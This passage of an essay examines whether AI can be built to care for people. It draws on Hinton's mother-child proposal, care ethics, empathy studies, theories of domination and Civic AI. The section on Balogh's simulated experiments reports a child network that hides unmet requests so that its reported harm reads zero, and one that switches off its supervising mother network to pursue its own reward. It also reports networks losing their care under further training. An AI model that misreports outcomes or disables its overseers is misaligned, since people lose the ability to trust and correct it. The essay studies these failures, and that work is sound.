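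The argument is a good one for a mother who cares wholeheartedly, but Noddings's Mr Smith, who found worrying about his mother an awful burden, might well take the pill. Hinton also says "most", so people would need the caring systems to restrain any that had stopped caring.

A system might also lose its care without choosing to, either gradually while learning something else or because its owners trained it out. The argument also implies that if developers gave a system a slightly mistaken idea of what was good for people, it would have the same reason to protect the mistake.

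### A mother network and a child network

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a small simulated world to study how care might persist through further learning. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, so a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves.

Balogh first proves that care won't appear by itself in a learner of this kind. If neither the child's reward nor its other sources of training depend on what happens to other people, the child learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. The one-line proof doesn't rule out that care might arise from richer training, but it supports Hinton's view that developers can't just make a system more intelligent and expect care to follow.

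The people in Balogh's world ask for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The child can also earn a reward from its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game that a child wants to keep playing. Sometimes the water is poisoned. The child can swap it for clean water, but this uses a step.

Balogh fixed in advance what counts as harm. Poisoning someone scores 0, missing a deadline scores 0.2 and anything harmless scores 1. The child then learns a measure that also takes account of the future. It scores each action by the worst outcome the child would have to accept after taking it, assuming that the child made the best possible choices from then on. Suppose Anna has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

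| Action | Score for immediate effect | Score including the future |
|---|---|---|
| Give Anna the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do a rushed version of its own task, which uses up the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carry on with its own task for one step | 1 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 |

Carrying on leaves no time to both swap the water and serve it, even though it looks harmless. During training, the mother network blocks harmful actions and takes the right one instead, and the child learns to reproduce the mother network's judgements. The child's own reward can't change the measure.

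When the child acts, a veto removes every action that scores below one half. The child then chooses among the remaining actions by its own reward, so here it must swap the water. If no action reaches one half, the child must choose one with the highest score.

### Why a veto and not a weight?

A gentler design would multiply the value of a harmful action by a weight below one, making harm less attractive to the child but not impossible. Suppose helping is worth 10 to the child and the weight is 0.1. A harmful action worth 50 then counts as 5, so the child helps, but one worth 200 counts as 20, so the child does harm. In general, if helping is worth *v* and the weight is *g*, the child does harm whenever the harmful action is worth more than *v*/*g*.

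With a smaller weight, it takes a larger bonus to keep the child from helping, but a large enough bonus always does. In one version of Balogh's world, a single bonus of just over 36 is enough at a weight of 0.5, about 3,400 at a weight of 0.01, and about 34 million at a weight of one millionth. Raising the regular reward for the child's own task is less dangerous, because a child that stops to help can collect the higher reward afterwards. Even so, a high enough regular reward keeps the child from helping at any weight above about 0.936.

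A fixed penalty for harm has a similar weakness. With a penalty of 1,000, the child prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003. A penalty can work if we know the most the child could gain, but nobody knows that limit for a superintelligence.

Hinton says that AI must care about people more than about itself. If "more" means only a greater weight, a large enough temptation could still outweigh that care. The veto gives care priority over any temptation, however large. The mothers in Hrdy's evidence seem closer to the weighted version, because their commitment could fail when the burden became too great. In this one respect, Balogh's child is stricter than the mothers Hinton asks developers to imitate.

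### What happened when the child went on learning

Balogh added another simulated world, in which the child has to answer a request without saying a harmful word, though it may draft the word privately and then replace it. He then trained the networks on an extra task, chosen because it made harmless and harmful speech look more alike inside the network. A program checked whether the network could still make every required judgement with a safety margin after each proposed change, and shortened or rejected the changes that failed.

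Balogh tested three versions of the resulting network from every starting request in both worlds, with two, three or four people present. Of the 486 episodes, 270 involved speech. The child completed all 270 without using the harmful word, and it caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486. In 54 water episodes, the water was poisoned and only one step remained, so the child couldn't help safely and let the deadline pass without poisoning anyone.

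Each version of the network faced 162 starting requests, and Balogh compared its choices with those of simpler designs:

| How the child chose | Requests ending in avoidable harm, of 162 | Harmless replies, of 90 speech requests | Average own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own reward only | 144 | 0 | 68.67 |
| With a veto on immediate harm only | 18 | 90 | 35.52 |
| With the learned measure and veto | 0 | 90 | 22.73 |

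The caring child gave up about two-thirds of the reward it could have earned. In all 18 failures in the middle row, the child carried on with its own task while there was still time to swap the poisoned water. The same mistake had spoiled one of five runs in an earlier test, which Balogh had registered in advance and reports as a failure overall.

Three networks went through the extra training without the safety check. Two came to forbid every action in some situations, so they could help nobody, and the third allowed the harmful word in 18 cases. Balogh had deliberately put their judgement under strain, but the result shows how a system could lose its care without wanting to, a possibility that Hinton's argument about motives doesn't cover.

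Another trial gave the child a way to hide unmet requests. A child that had learned from reports of harm hid requests on almost every step. Its reported harm was zero, but the real harm was twenty-two times the unavoidable level. A child that judged actions by what actually happened to people did not hide requests when someone would suffer for it. A superintelligence that cared about people's satisfaction ratings might go wrong in the same way as the first child.

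### How far the experiment reaches

These guarantees hold only in worlds that Balogh has described completely. The child needs a correct model of what its actions lead to and a list of harms written by people. Its measure sorts every situation and action into 27 types. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, or let the water run out, the old measure allowed some actions that led to harm, because the types left those facts out. Human needs are harder to list than the facts about serving water. Noddings would add that a carer has to find out what this particular person needs, which may not be on any list.

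Balogh also didn't test a child more capable than its mother. In some trials he raised the reward for the child's own task thirtyfold, from 2 to 60, which gave it a much stronger incentive to neglect people but no better way of getting round the veto. Hinton is worried about a machine that could get round it.

Balogh says he has no general result on whether a caring system would choose to keep its care. He assumed that the veto and the safety check were protected, so the child could not remove them. In one trial, the child could switch off its mother during training to stop her interrupting its own task. It did so when the reward for helping was less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. The measure covered harm to the people who asked for water, but not to the mother.

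## Can a machine care, or only act as if it did?

Balogh's child network gave up most of its reward to keep people from drinking poisoned water, but nobody would say that it was fond of them. Whether it cared about them depends on what "care" means. A woman may care for a man with a broken hip by meeting his needs, such as by bringing him meals. She may also be reliably disposed to put his good first, so that she would come even in the snow or without pay. And she may feel concern for him and be upset when he is in pain.

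Practical help, concern and commitment usually go together, but a person can have one without another. An agency nurse may bring a patient's meals today and leave tomorrow for a better job. A daughter who lives abroad may worry constantly about her parents but give them no practical help. A surgeon who stopped feeling anything for his patients years ago may still always treat them thoroughly.

### What each theory asks of a carer

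The theories in earlier sections differ over which of these a carer must have:

| Position | Meeting needs | Reliable disposition | Feeling concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck's definition of care | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Collins's dependency principle | Required, at reasonable cost | Not required | Not required |
| Noddings's caring relation | The carer must act for the other, but may fail | Required only while the encounter lasts | Required, as engrossment |
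| MacIntyre's just generosity | Required | Required, since it is a virtue | Required, as affection |
| Hinton's proposal | Required | Required | Helpful, but his argument works without it |

Bubeck had human carers in mind, but a machine that fed a paralysed man would meet most of her definition of care. Noddings and MacIntyre require something a machine may be unable to supply. Hinton talks about maternal instincts, as Rogelberg reported, but his argument requires only that an AI put people first and would not choose to stop.

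### Thagard's argument from chemistry

Paul Thagard's objection to Hinton runs roughly as follows:

1. Maternal care requires certain emotions.
2. Those emotions depend on hormones, neurotransmitters and other bodily mechanisms.
3. Computers have no such mechanisms.
4. So a computer can't care as a mother does.

Thagard has long held that the brain is a chemical computer as well as an electrical one, and that cognitive scientists are wrong to study only the electrical part. Hormones, for example, can change how large parts of the brain respond. On this view, copying only the pattern of signals between a mother's neurons would not reproduce her attachment.

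Thagard's argument is weakest where it moves from what emotions depend on in mammals to what they must depend on anywhere. A heart is made of muscle, but a mechanical pump can do its job. Engineers could also write software that imitates a hormone's effects by making every part of a network respond more strongly to a baby's cry. Thagard could answer that this would only simulate an emotion. The philosopher John Searle similarly remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched.

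A computer that simulates rain makes nothing wet, but one that simulates adding up a bill really does add it up. The disposition to put someone first seems to be like the sum, because a system that always acted on that priority would have it. Feeling may be more like the rain. Nobody has a settled account of what produces feeling, so Thagard may be right that computers can't have it, but the argument from chemistry doesn't prove it.

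Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems* includes a reply to Thagard that accepts his conclusion but denies that biochemistry is the whole problem. According to the reply, real maternal care also needs felt reciprocity between emotional beings. Simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas a mother's care is categorical, meaning that she doesn't give it to get something else. This is a better objection, because a machine that is kind only while kindness serves its goals will stop when it no longer does. Boran similarly argues that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how a machine will behave once its incentives change.

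Still, a priority can be categorical without feeling, as Balogh's veto was. We can learn little about a superintelligence from his simulated world, but it does count against the idea that a system without feelings can only be strategic.

### Computers that "don't give a damn"

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was explaining why they couldn't understand ordinary language. People follow a story about a humiliated man partly because humiliation matters in their own lives. Haugeland thought a system with nothing at stake would miss the point of much of what people say.

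Today's chatbots follow such stories very well, so he seems to have been wrong about what a system needs to use language competently. He may still have been right that nothing matters to such a system. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a reassuring conclusion from a similar idea. She argued in *Robot says* that a lack of needs and desires, not of intelligence, stands in the way of all-powerful AI.

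That reassurance depends on what a desire is. A chess program doesn't long to win, but it will take an undefended queen. An AI could likewise pursue a goal persistently without caring whether it succeeded, and its indifference wouldn't make the people in its way any safer. But if a system can be dangerous without wanting anything in Boden's sense, it might also be dependably helpful without such wants.

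This is the basis of the functional reply to Thagard and Haugeland. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. On this view, a man who depends on a machine for his insulin needs it to detect when he is ill, act in time, and keep doing so even when this conflicts with its other goals. If it does this for the rest of his life, he has what he needed from a carer, whatever happens inside the machine.

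*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, defends machine empathy on different grounds. It proposes that an AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare, partly because an AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect humans. For example, a person may sympathise more easily with a friend than with a stranger, whereas a chatbot can be equally patient with both. This is a fair defence of comforting words, but care also has to meet practical needs, such as a sick man's need for insulin.

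### Robots in the sickroom

Designers of care robots have faced these questions in practice. In a 2013 article, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe used Tronto's virtues of care to assess robots for hospitals and nursing homes. She compared a robot that lifts patients by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears to lift them. Either can get a patient out of bed safely, but the nurse in the suit is close enough to notice if he winces, adjust her grip, and talk with him as she works. Van Wynsberghe therefore judges a robot by how it changes the care around it, without having to decide whether the robot cares.

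Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, pointed out in 2011 that most discussion of "carebots" was about the patients. She asked how the robots would affect the people who might otherwise have done the caring. A son who hands his father over to a machine may lose something valuable, since looking after someone is one way people learn patience and come to understand another person's needs. Vallor didn't conclude that families should refuse such machines. If a robot does the lifting, an exhausted son may have enough energy to sit and talk to his father.

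The companion robot ElliQ is a modest example of this kind of support. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, it prompts users to contact loved ones and keep up their social routines. Its value doesn't depend on whether it is fond of anyone. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, recommend a similar aim for AI in general.

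Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also warns about imitated care. An imitation may deceive an old man into thinking that his robot loves him. Even if he isn't deceived, it may do harm by being so agreeable that he stops ringing his sister. Telling him that it is a machine would address the deception but wouldn't keep him in touch with her.

### Do people prefer the machine's words?

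*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many experiments psychologists have run on sympathetic messages from AI. It finds that people rate language written by AI as more empathic than language written by humans, but rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in all. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a human and one by GPT-4. In the first experiment, 54 people who didn't know which was which rated the AI's replies at 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the humans' at 3.50. The human replies set a high standard, since the researchers had chosen the five best of ten writers.

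In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers on a Toronto crisis line. Readers rated the AI's replies 0.83 of a point higher when they didn't know who had written each one, and 0.38 higher when they did. However, the volunteers were used to comforting people by telephone, and a good telephone voice may not come across in writing. The readers were also judging replies to someone else's troubles.

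In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues tested whether the label "human" or "AI" alone changes how empathic a reply seems, in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the basic design, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants believed that another participant was writing theirs, and half believed that an AI was. Those who believed a person had replied found the reply more empathic.

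Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. A *d* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated that study with a different AI model and found a somewhat larger effect.

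Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had participants read advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, and varied both the real author and the label. In the first experiment, the label made no clear difference, but the researchers had to exclude 288 of the 931 participants, who couldn't correctly recall what they had been told. In the second, every page carried a reminder, and advice with the AI label scored lower for quality and for sharing the friend's emotions.

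| Experiment | People | Comparison | Which scored higher | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, first | 54 | AI or human text, no label | AI text, for compassion | 0.73 |
| Festor and colleagues, second | 500 | AI or human text | AI text, for quality | 0.53 |
| Festor and colleagues, second | 500 | AI or human label | Human label, for quality | 0.26 |
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | 725 | AI or human label, all text by AI | Human label, for empathy | 0.34 |
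| Zhao | 272 | AI or human label, all text by AI | Human label, for empathy | 0.47 |

The penalty for being labeled as an AI may roughly cancel out the advantage of the AI's wording. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people received replies about their own situations. When the replies were accurately labeled, people who heard from an AI felt as well understood as those who heard from a human.

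### What people choose

People may rate a machine's sympathy above a human's and still choose the human's more often. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose repeatedly between two truthfully labelled decks of replies, one marked "HUMAN" and the other "AI". In the first experiment, 152 people imagined themselves in painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had just died. They chose the human deck 57 per cent of the time, but rated the AI's replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale.

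Some of this gap reflects who wrote the human replies. Undergraduate research assistants wrote them for the first two experiments. When the researchers switched to the better human replies from Ovsyannikova's study, the AI's lead fell to about a fifth of a point. Participants also chose humans more often, 62 per cent of the time.

In a fourth experiment, 148 people described events from their own lives. *The AI empathy paradox* reports that people chose humans between 57 and 62 per cent of the time across all four experiments, and calls this a wide margin. The preference was consistent but not overwhelming, since people still picked the machine in about two cases out of five.

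In a study by Rubin and colleagues, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care*, many participants chose to wait for a human's reply when they could have had an AI's at once. Some waited just so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. Improving the AI's wording could not have given them a human reader.

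Replies that showed an understanding of someone's feelings scored nearly the same whether they were labelled as human or machine, but replies that expressed shared feeling or a wish to help scored higher when people thought a human had written them. So people seem willing to believe that a machine understands them, but less willing to believe that it feels for them or wants their good. The evidence on wanting their good is mixed, because Festor and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on replies that expressed a wish to help, though the difference narrowly missed their strict threshold.

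### Why the ratings can't settle whether the system cares

In Rubin's studies, an AI wrote the replies under both labels. Whatever the system felt, if anything, was the same for both groups, but their ratings differed. The ratings therefore depended on what people believed about the writer, and they can't show whether those beliefs were true.

High ratings for the AI's wording don't show that it cares, either. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest that models do well because they have learned a template people like, which includes paraphrasing what someone said and validating their feelings. The psychologist Mark Thornton compares the result to a crowd guessing an animal's weight at a fair, where individual guesses are often far off but their average is close. Similarly, a model that has learned from millions of human attempts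 at comfort can leave out the clumsy parts. Either mechanism would produce the same comforting words whether or not the system felt anything.

These studies do bear on Noddings's other condition, that the cared-for recognises the care. They show that people can easily feel cared for when they read a machine's words. But care has to exist before anyone can recognise it. If the system feels no engrossment, the participants who felt cared for by it were mistaken, and on Noddings's account they weren't in a caring relation.

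The experiments also did not test the system's disposition, since it gave up nothing by replying kindly. To find out whether an AI puts people first, researchers have to give it a reason not to, as Balogh did when he raised the reward for neglecting people. They also need to check what it does when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

### Safety and the worth of the relationship

People living under a superintelligence would be safe only if it kept giving priority to their good even when it would benefit more from doing something else. Even if Thagard is right about feeling, that doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would do this. Feeling would matter to safety if it made that priority steadier, as it often does in people. A father who loves his daughter doesn't need to remind himself every morning to feed her. But some of the mothers in Hrdy's evidence who abandoned their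 babies did have feeling, and a loving parent can still give a child the wrong medicine by mistake.

Expressions of feeling are also a poor guide to what a machine will do. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value human empathy partly because it is a sign of closeness and future commitment. A friend who sits up half the night with you has shown that she will probably help again next month. The signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated, because a chatbot can produce the same words for millions of people. Someone who still reads those words as he would read his friend's may trust the system with far more than he should. Festor and colleagues raise this worry because their participants credited AI with empathy even when they knew it was AI.

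Feeling matters much more to what the relationship is worth. Suppose a woman in a nursing home gets a warm message signed by her grandson every morning. After two years she learns that software wrote all of them and that he never read her answers. The messages cheered her up, but she wanted him to be thinking of her. If she had known from the start that a machine was writing them, she might still have enjoyed them, particularly if she had no grandson, but she wouldn't have taken them as a sign that anyone loved her.

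A superintelligence that felt nothing might keep people safe and well for centuries, and they would be right to prefer it to one that felt tenderness but was mistaken about what was good for them. Noddings would still say that nobody was caring for them, and MacIntyre would compare it to a son who changes his father's sheets in icy silence. People could reasonably mind this, but they would have to look to each other for that care.

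## When does care by a stronger party become domination?

Affection doesn't stop one person from running another's life. A woman may love her disabled brother and still choose his clothes, vet his friends and feel hurt when he objects. Critics of care ethics, many of them feminists, have argued that placing such a high value on caring relations makes these wrongs hard to see.

### Carers who cannot leave

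The philosophers Sarah Hoagland and Claudia Card both criticised Noddings's *Caring* in 1990 out of concern for the carer. Hoagland objected to using the relationship between mother and baby as a model for ethics. A baby owes its mother no care in return, but in a marriage that followed this model, the wife would attend to her husband's projects while he never asked about hers. Such one-way care can keep an exploitative marriage going for decades.

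Such a marriage can meet Noddings's definition of a caring relation even if the husband bullies his wife, because she is engrossed in him and acts for him, and he recognises that she does.

Noddings also gave the wife little ground for leaving. She discussed a woman who killed her sleeping husband after he had abused her and their children. Noddings didn't condemn the woman but thought she had acted under a diminished ethical ideal because she had given up the possibility of caring for him. Hoagland replied that someone who recognises abuse and withdraws from it hasn't diminished herself and may have grown.

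Noddings said carers must look after themselves, but mainly so that they can go on caring. A battered wife has a better reason to leave her husband, which is that she matters as much as he does. Card thought an ethic of care needed justice to supply such reasons.

Card also wrote that women may feel misplaced gratitude towards men who could treat them worse than they do. A woman may sincerely thank her husband for letting her visit her sister, although he had no right to forbid it. MacIntyre counted gratitude among the virtues of a good receiver, but this kind of gratitude helps to keep her subordinate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Card among those who suspect care ethics of being a "slave morality", Friedrich Nietzsche's term for a code in which oppressed people treat their own subservience as a virtue.

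### Help on whose terms?

Disability-rights critics were more worried about the person receiving care. In 1995 the philosopher Anita Silvers pointed out that helpers can usually choose how they help, but the people they help can't choose how they are helped, because if they refuse what is offered they may get nothing. Suppose a man needs someone to lift him out of bed. If a neighbour comes at nine out of kindness, the man is badly placed to ask the neighbour to come at seven. If he has a right to assistance and the money to hire someone, he can choose the time and dismiss an assistant who is rough with him. Silvers feared that replacing equality with care would produce an even more oppressive paternalism.

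Jenny Morris, a British writer who was paralysed in an accident, argued that the ideology of caring had led people to see disabled people as powerless. The independent living movement, to which she belonged, defined independence as having control over the help one receives, rather than doing everything for oneself. A woman who can't dress herself is independent in this sense if she decides who dresses her, when, and in what. Morris later looked for an ethics of care that would promote human rights, so she didn't think care and rights had to conflict.

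Kittay accepts much of this. She agrees that carers have often been overbearing, and she came to believe that good care needs the recipient's endorsement. But she thinks the ideal of independence excludes some disabled people. Her daughter Sesha can't hire an assistant, instruct her or dismiss her, and if respect depends on being in charge of one's own help, Sesha will get very little. Kittay also worries that an employer who thinks of his assistant as a replacement for his own arms may forget that she gets tired.

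Silvers seems right about the man who wants to get up at seven, and Kittay about Sesha. Their positions are closer than they look, since Sesha also needs protection from bad carers. She can't protect herself, so a proxy or an inspector has to do it for her.

### Care as a reason for empire

Colonial powers imposed what they called care on peoples who hadn't asked for it. *Colonialism and Its Others* (Narayan, 1995) examines how so many people in the colonising countries came to think of empire as an obligation. By 1914 European powers held roughly 85 per cent of the earth. Narayan doesn't deny that they did it for money, but she thinks they rarely justified it by crude self-interest. They said they were looking after childlike people who needed guidance. On this account, forced conversion saved souls and work on colonial sugar estates taught good habits.

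Narayan argues that this talk mainly benefited the colonisers, because it let them take part in domination with a clear conscience. If so, sincere concern for the weaker party does not prevent domination. A district officer might really have lain awake worrying about the welfare of "his" villagers, as Mr Smith did about his mother.

The colonisers also decided who counted as dependent on whom. Narayan quotes John Stuart Mill's description of the West Indian colonies as places where England found it convenient to produce sugar, using English capital. The description leaves out the people who cut the cane. They were officially portrayed as dependent on England, even though England depended on their labour.

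A care ethicist can rightly answer that colonial rule was bad care because the rulers didn't listen, but the rulers were judging their own care and would have denied this. Narayan doesn't think care ethics is uniquely at fault. Most liberal theorists of rights had no difficulty supporting colonialism, and she doubts that any moral theory is immune to such uses. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* (2020) treats care ethicists and postcolonial feminists as possible allies.

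Narayan also doubts that the powerful give up such beliefs through their own reasoning or sympathy. In her account, colonised people brought about change by protesting and rebelling. They claimed the same rights as their rulers and described the supposed protection as force and exploitation.

### Who has the authority to say what care is?

Tronto had already warned in *Moral Boundaries* that care tends towards paternalism and towards favouring one's own. A nurse who knows more about wounds than her patient does may come to think she also knows how he should spend his time. Parents devoted to their own children may stop noticing other people's. Tronto's remedy was to make care part of a just and democratic politics, in which people argue openly about who needs what. Narayan adds that no account of people's needs will be complete unless the powerless have a real part in defining them.

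The political scientist Steven Teles makes a similar point in reply to Gopnik's essay on caregiving. Teles (2023), in *Egalitarian Pluralism*, says that to call a relationship asymmetrical is just another way of saying that it involves authority. Citizens disagree deeply about what separates care from abuse or exploitation, so it matters who has the last word. He sorts political positions by how far they spread the cost of care and by whom they trust to decide what it should be like:

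| Position | How far society shares the cost | Who decides what care is like |
|---|---|---|
| Progressivism | Widely | Mainly licensed professionals |
| Corporate productivism | Little, with employers paying through benefits | Mainly professionals |
| Libertarianism | Little | Individuals and families |
| Redistributive pluralism | Widely | Many different families and communities |

Teles prefers redistributive pluralism, such as a child benefit that gives parents money and lets them choose between a nursery, a grandmother and staying at home. He admits that progressives will dislike it, because some families will use the money to keep women at home. The benefit protects parents from officials but does less to protect children from their parents. Narayan cites evidence that many families in India gave daughters less food and medical care than sons, apparently without meaning to. Money alone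 wouldn't have helped those girls much if their parents had kept spending it the same way.

Technology companies now talk about care too. Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, notes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude refers to genuine care and to users' wellbeing, while OpenAI recommends care work for people who lose their jobs. Caroline Green, who directs research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, calls it "care-washing" when such language covers for conduct that serves the company. She also fears that people who accept that software can "care" will come to expect less of care. Her essay doesn't show that these companies are insincere, and Narayan's history suggests that their sincerity might not matter much. Green's more useful proposal is that people who give and receive care should help set minimum standards, which outsiders could then hold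 the companies to.

### Kittay and Held on unequal power

Kittay's main reply to the charge of domination is that unequal power is an ordinary part of looking after someone. In *Love's Labor*, she reserves the word "domination" for using power over another person against her interests and for purposes that have no moral legitimacy. A father who straps his screaming toddler into a car seat uses power over her but doesn't dominate her, whereas a carer who hides an old woman's phone so that she can't complain dominates her. The person receiving care can also dominate the carer. A rich man who can't get out of bed without his live-in carer may still bully her, knowing that she would lose her home along with her job.

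Kittay's distinction between inequality of power and domination is sensible, since otherwise every parent would count as dominating their child. But somebody has to judge what is in the weaker person's interests and which purposes are legitimate. Colonial administrators, for example, would readily have said that they ruled in their subjects' interests and for legitimate purposes, so by their own judgment they would not have met Kittay's definition of domination.

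Held answers by putting justice inside caring relations. Narayan agrees that justice is needed, but uses the neglected daughters to question Held's view that there can be care without justice. She argues that the girls in those families would not get adequate care until they had more justice. She suggests that care and justice can each provide "enabling conditions" for the other. A campaign for daughters' rights may lead parents to feed them properly, and concern for the suffering of the poor may lead a country to grant rights to medical care. Narayan's suggestion fits the evidence better than Held's claim that care is the wider setting for justice, though it gives no general rule about which should come first.

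### The kind master

Kittay's definition is about what the stronger party does with her power, whereas republican philosophers are concerned with what she could do with it. In their tradition, a slave is unfree even if his master is gentle and never gives him an order, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow, and so the slave has to keep him in a good mood.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the idea its best-known modern form. One party dominates another to the extent that:

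1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it could do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect choices that are open to the other.

Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax inspector interferes with a shopkeeper but needn't dominate him, because the shopkeeper can appeal, complain to the newspapers and vote against the government. Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test" for freedom in his sense, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer.

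The two definitions disagree about some important cases:

| Relationship | Domination in Kittay's sense? | Domination in Pettit's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A carer hides a woman's phone, and nobody checks on them | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse makes a patient stay in bed, and he can appeal to someone who will overrule her if she is wrong | No | No |
| A devoted son has sole charge of his father, whom nobody else visits | No | Yes |
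| A superintelligence treats people well, and nobody can overrule it | No | Yes |

Most people would probably want someone to look in now and then, however devoted the son was. That supports Pettit's view, but it doesn't mean the son has wronged his father, and Kittay's narrower word is useful for making that distinction.

### Living as a pet

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of intelligent computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster however well the computers treated people. People would be free only for as long as the computers allowed it, just as a dog has the run of the house only for as long as its owner likes.

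Robert Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly superintelligence might avoid being a master. It might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. Sparrow thinks it would be better if the superintelligence asked people what they wanted and then did it, but that this still wouldn't be enough. A government that respects its citizens' freedom has to listen to them, and must also risk being thrown out if it doesn't. People who couldn't remove a superintelligence would be relying on its willingness to keep listening.

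Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence's builders could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, people would remain at its mercy, because it would still be able to harm them if it wanted to. To preserve human freedom, the machine would have to be incapable of acting against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that a machine with fixed motives would be unable to correct any mistake its makers had made about people's interests. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

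A guarantee of good motives would surely matter more than Sparrow allows. A man doesn't normally feel enslaved by a neighbour who could strangle him but never would, although the neighbour could also be arrested for it. Sparrow's argument is strongest when people have neither a guarantee of good motives nor police to protect them, which is probably how things would be.

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument also applies to an all-powerful, perfectly good God, who could interfere in people's choices and whom they could not control or remove. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks that many people who care about freedom would not want to go that far, and that they should instead reject the premise that people should want to be completely free of domination.

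Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly AI has made humanity rich and decadent, and people decide to wipe out other civilisations in the galaxy before these can become a threat. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests and the slaughter goes ahead, while in the second it can and stops them. He thinks the second AI is plainly better, even though it dominates people. In his view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them for the right reasons. He compares this to Anca Gheaus's argument that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power altogether would also remove the intimacy and care that children need.

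Luck's example shows that preventing a massacre can be worth a loss of freedom. But his AI steps in to protect the aliens, so the example doesn't show that it may overrule people for their own good, as a paternalistic carer does. The comparison with parents doesn't show this either, and Luck declines to argue that adults are like children in the relevant way. The comparison with God is also awkward, because believers take God to be good by nature, whereas people would have to find out whether a machine was good. Luck says he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

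### Many small systems

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green propose many local AI systems instead of one that looks after everybody, so that there is no single master. They call this approach Civic AI. Tang also starts from Hinton's mother and baby, but warned in a Tokyo talk that bad care leaves people "trapped with this very caring AI" (Tang, 2026). Tang and Green call each local system a *kami*, after the Japanese spirits that belong to a particular river or village and have no ambitions beyond it.

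Tang and Green (2025), in *6-Pack of Care*, give the example of a chatbot for people in England who look after relatives. It answers questions about caregiving using material from support organisations. When Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it didn't know.

The framework has six principles. Tronto's phases of care supply the first five, and Tang and Green added symbiosis:

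1. **Attentiveness:** find out what the people affected need, especially those whom institutions overlook, before building anything.
2. **Responsibility:** commit in advance to what the system will do, who answers for it and what happens if it fails.
3. **Competence:** do the work well and in a way that people can check.
4. **Responsiveness:** let people who suffer harm contest the result and force a repair.
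5. **Solidarity:** make systems work together, so that people can leave one provider for another and take their data with them.
6. **Symbiosis:** keep each system local and limited, and ready to hand over its work or shut down.

These principles deal with several earlier criticisms. Hoagland wanted carers to be free to leave, and solidarity gives the same freedom to the people receiving care. Responsiveness lets them say when care has gone wrong, as Silvers and Narayan wanted. Since a community can shut its system down, the system's power isn't arbitrary in Pettit's sense.

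### 447 citizens

Their main evidence comes from Taiwan, where in 2024 fraudsters were flooding the internet with advertisements in which AI-made copies of well-known people recommended false investments and cures. The government didn't want to censor the internet. Instead, as Tang described in a speech in March 2026, it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and then selected 447 by lottery to resemble the population as a whole. They met online in 44 groups of about ten and discussed questions such as how platforms should check advertisers and who should pay when a victim loses money. AI tools transcribed the discussions, sorted the arguments and identified where people agreed.

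Eighty-five per cent of participants endorsed the main package of recommendations, and the rest said they could live with it. Tang reports that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year, and credits this to giving people a voice. That probably mattered, but in July 2024 Taiwan also passed a law that made platforms verify their advertisers and exposed them to liability for fraud. Imposing the same rules without consulting anyone might have reduced the advertisements about as much, though perhaps with less public support.

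The case is good evidence that AI can help ordinary people reach agreement on a difficult subject. It is much weaker evidence that they could control a powerful AI, because the software only took notes while people made the decisions. If it had summarised someone's argument wrongly, that person could have said so.

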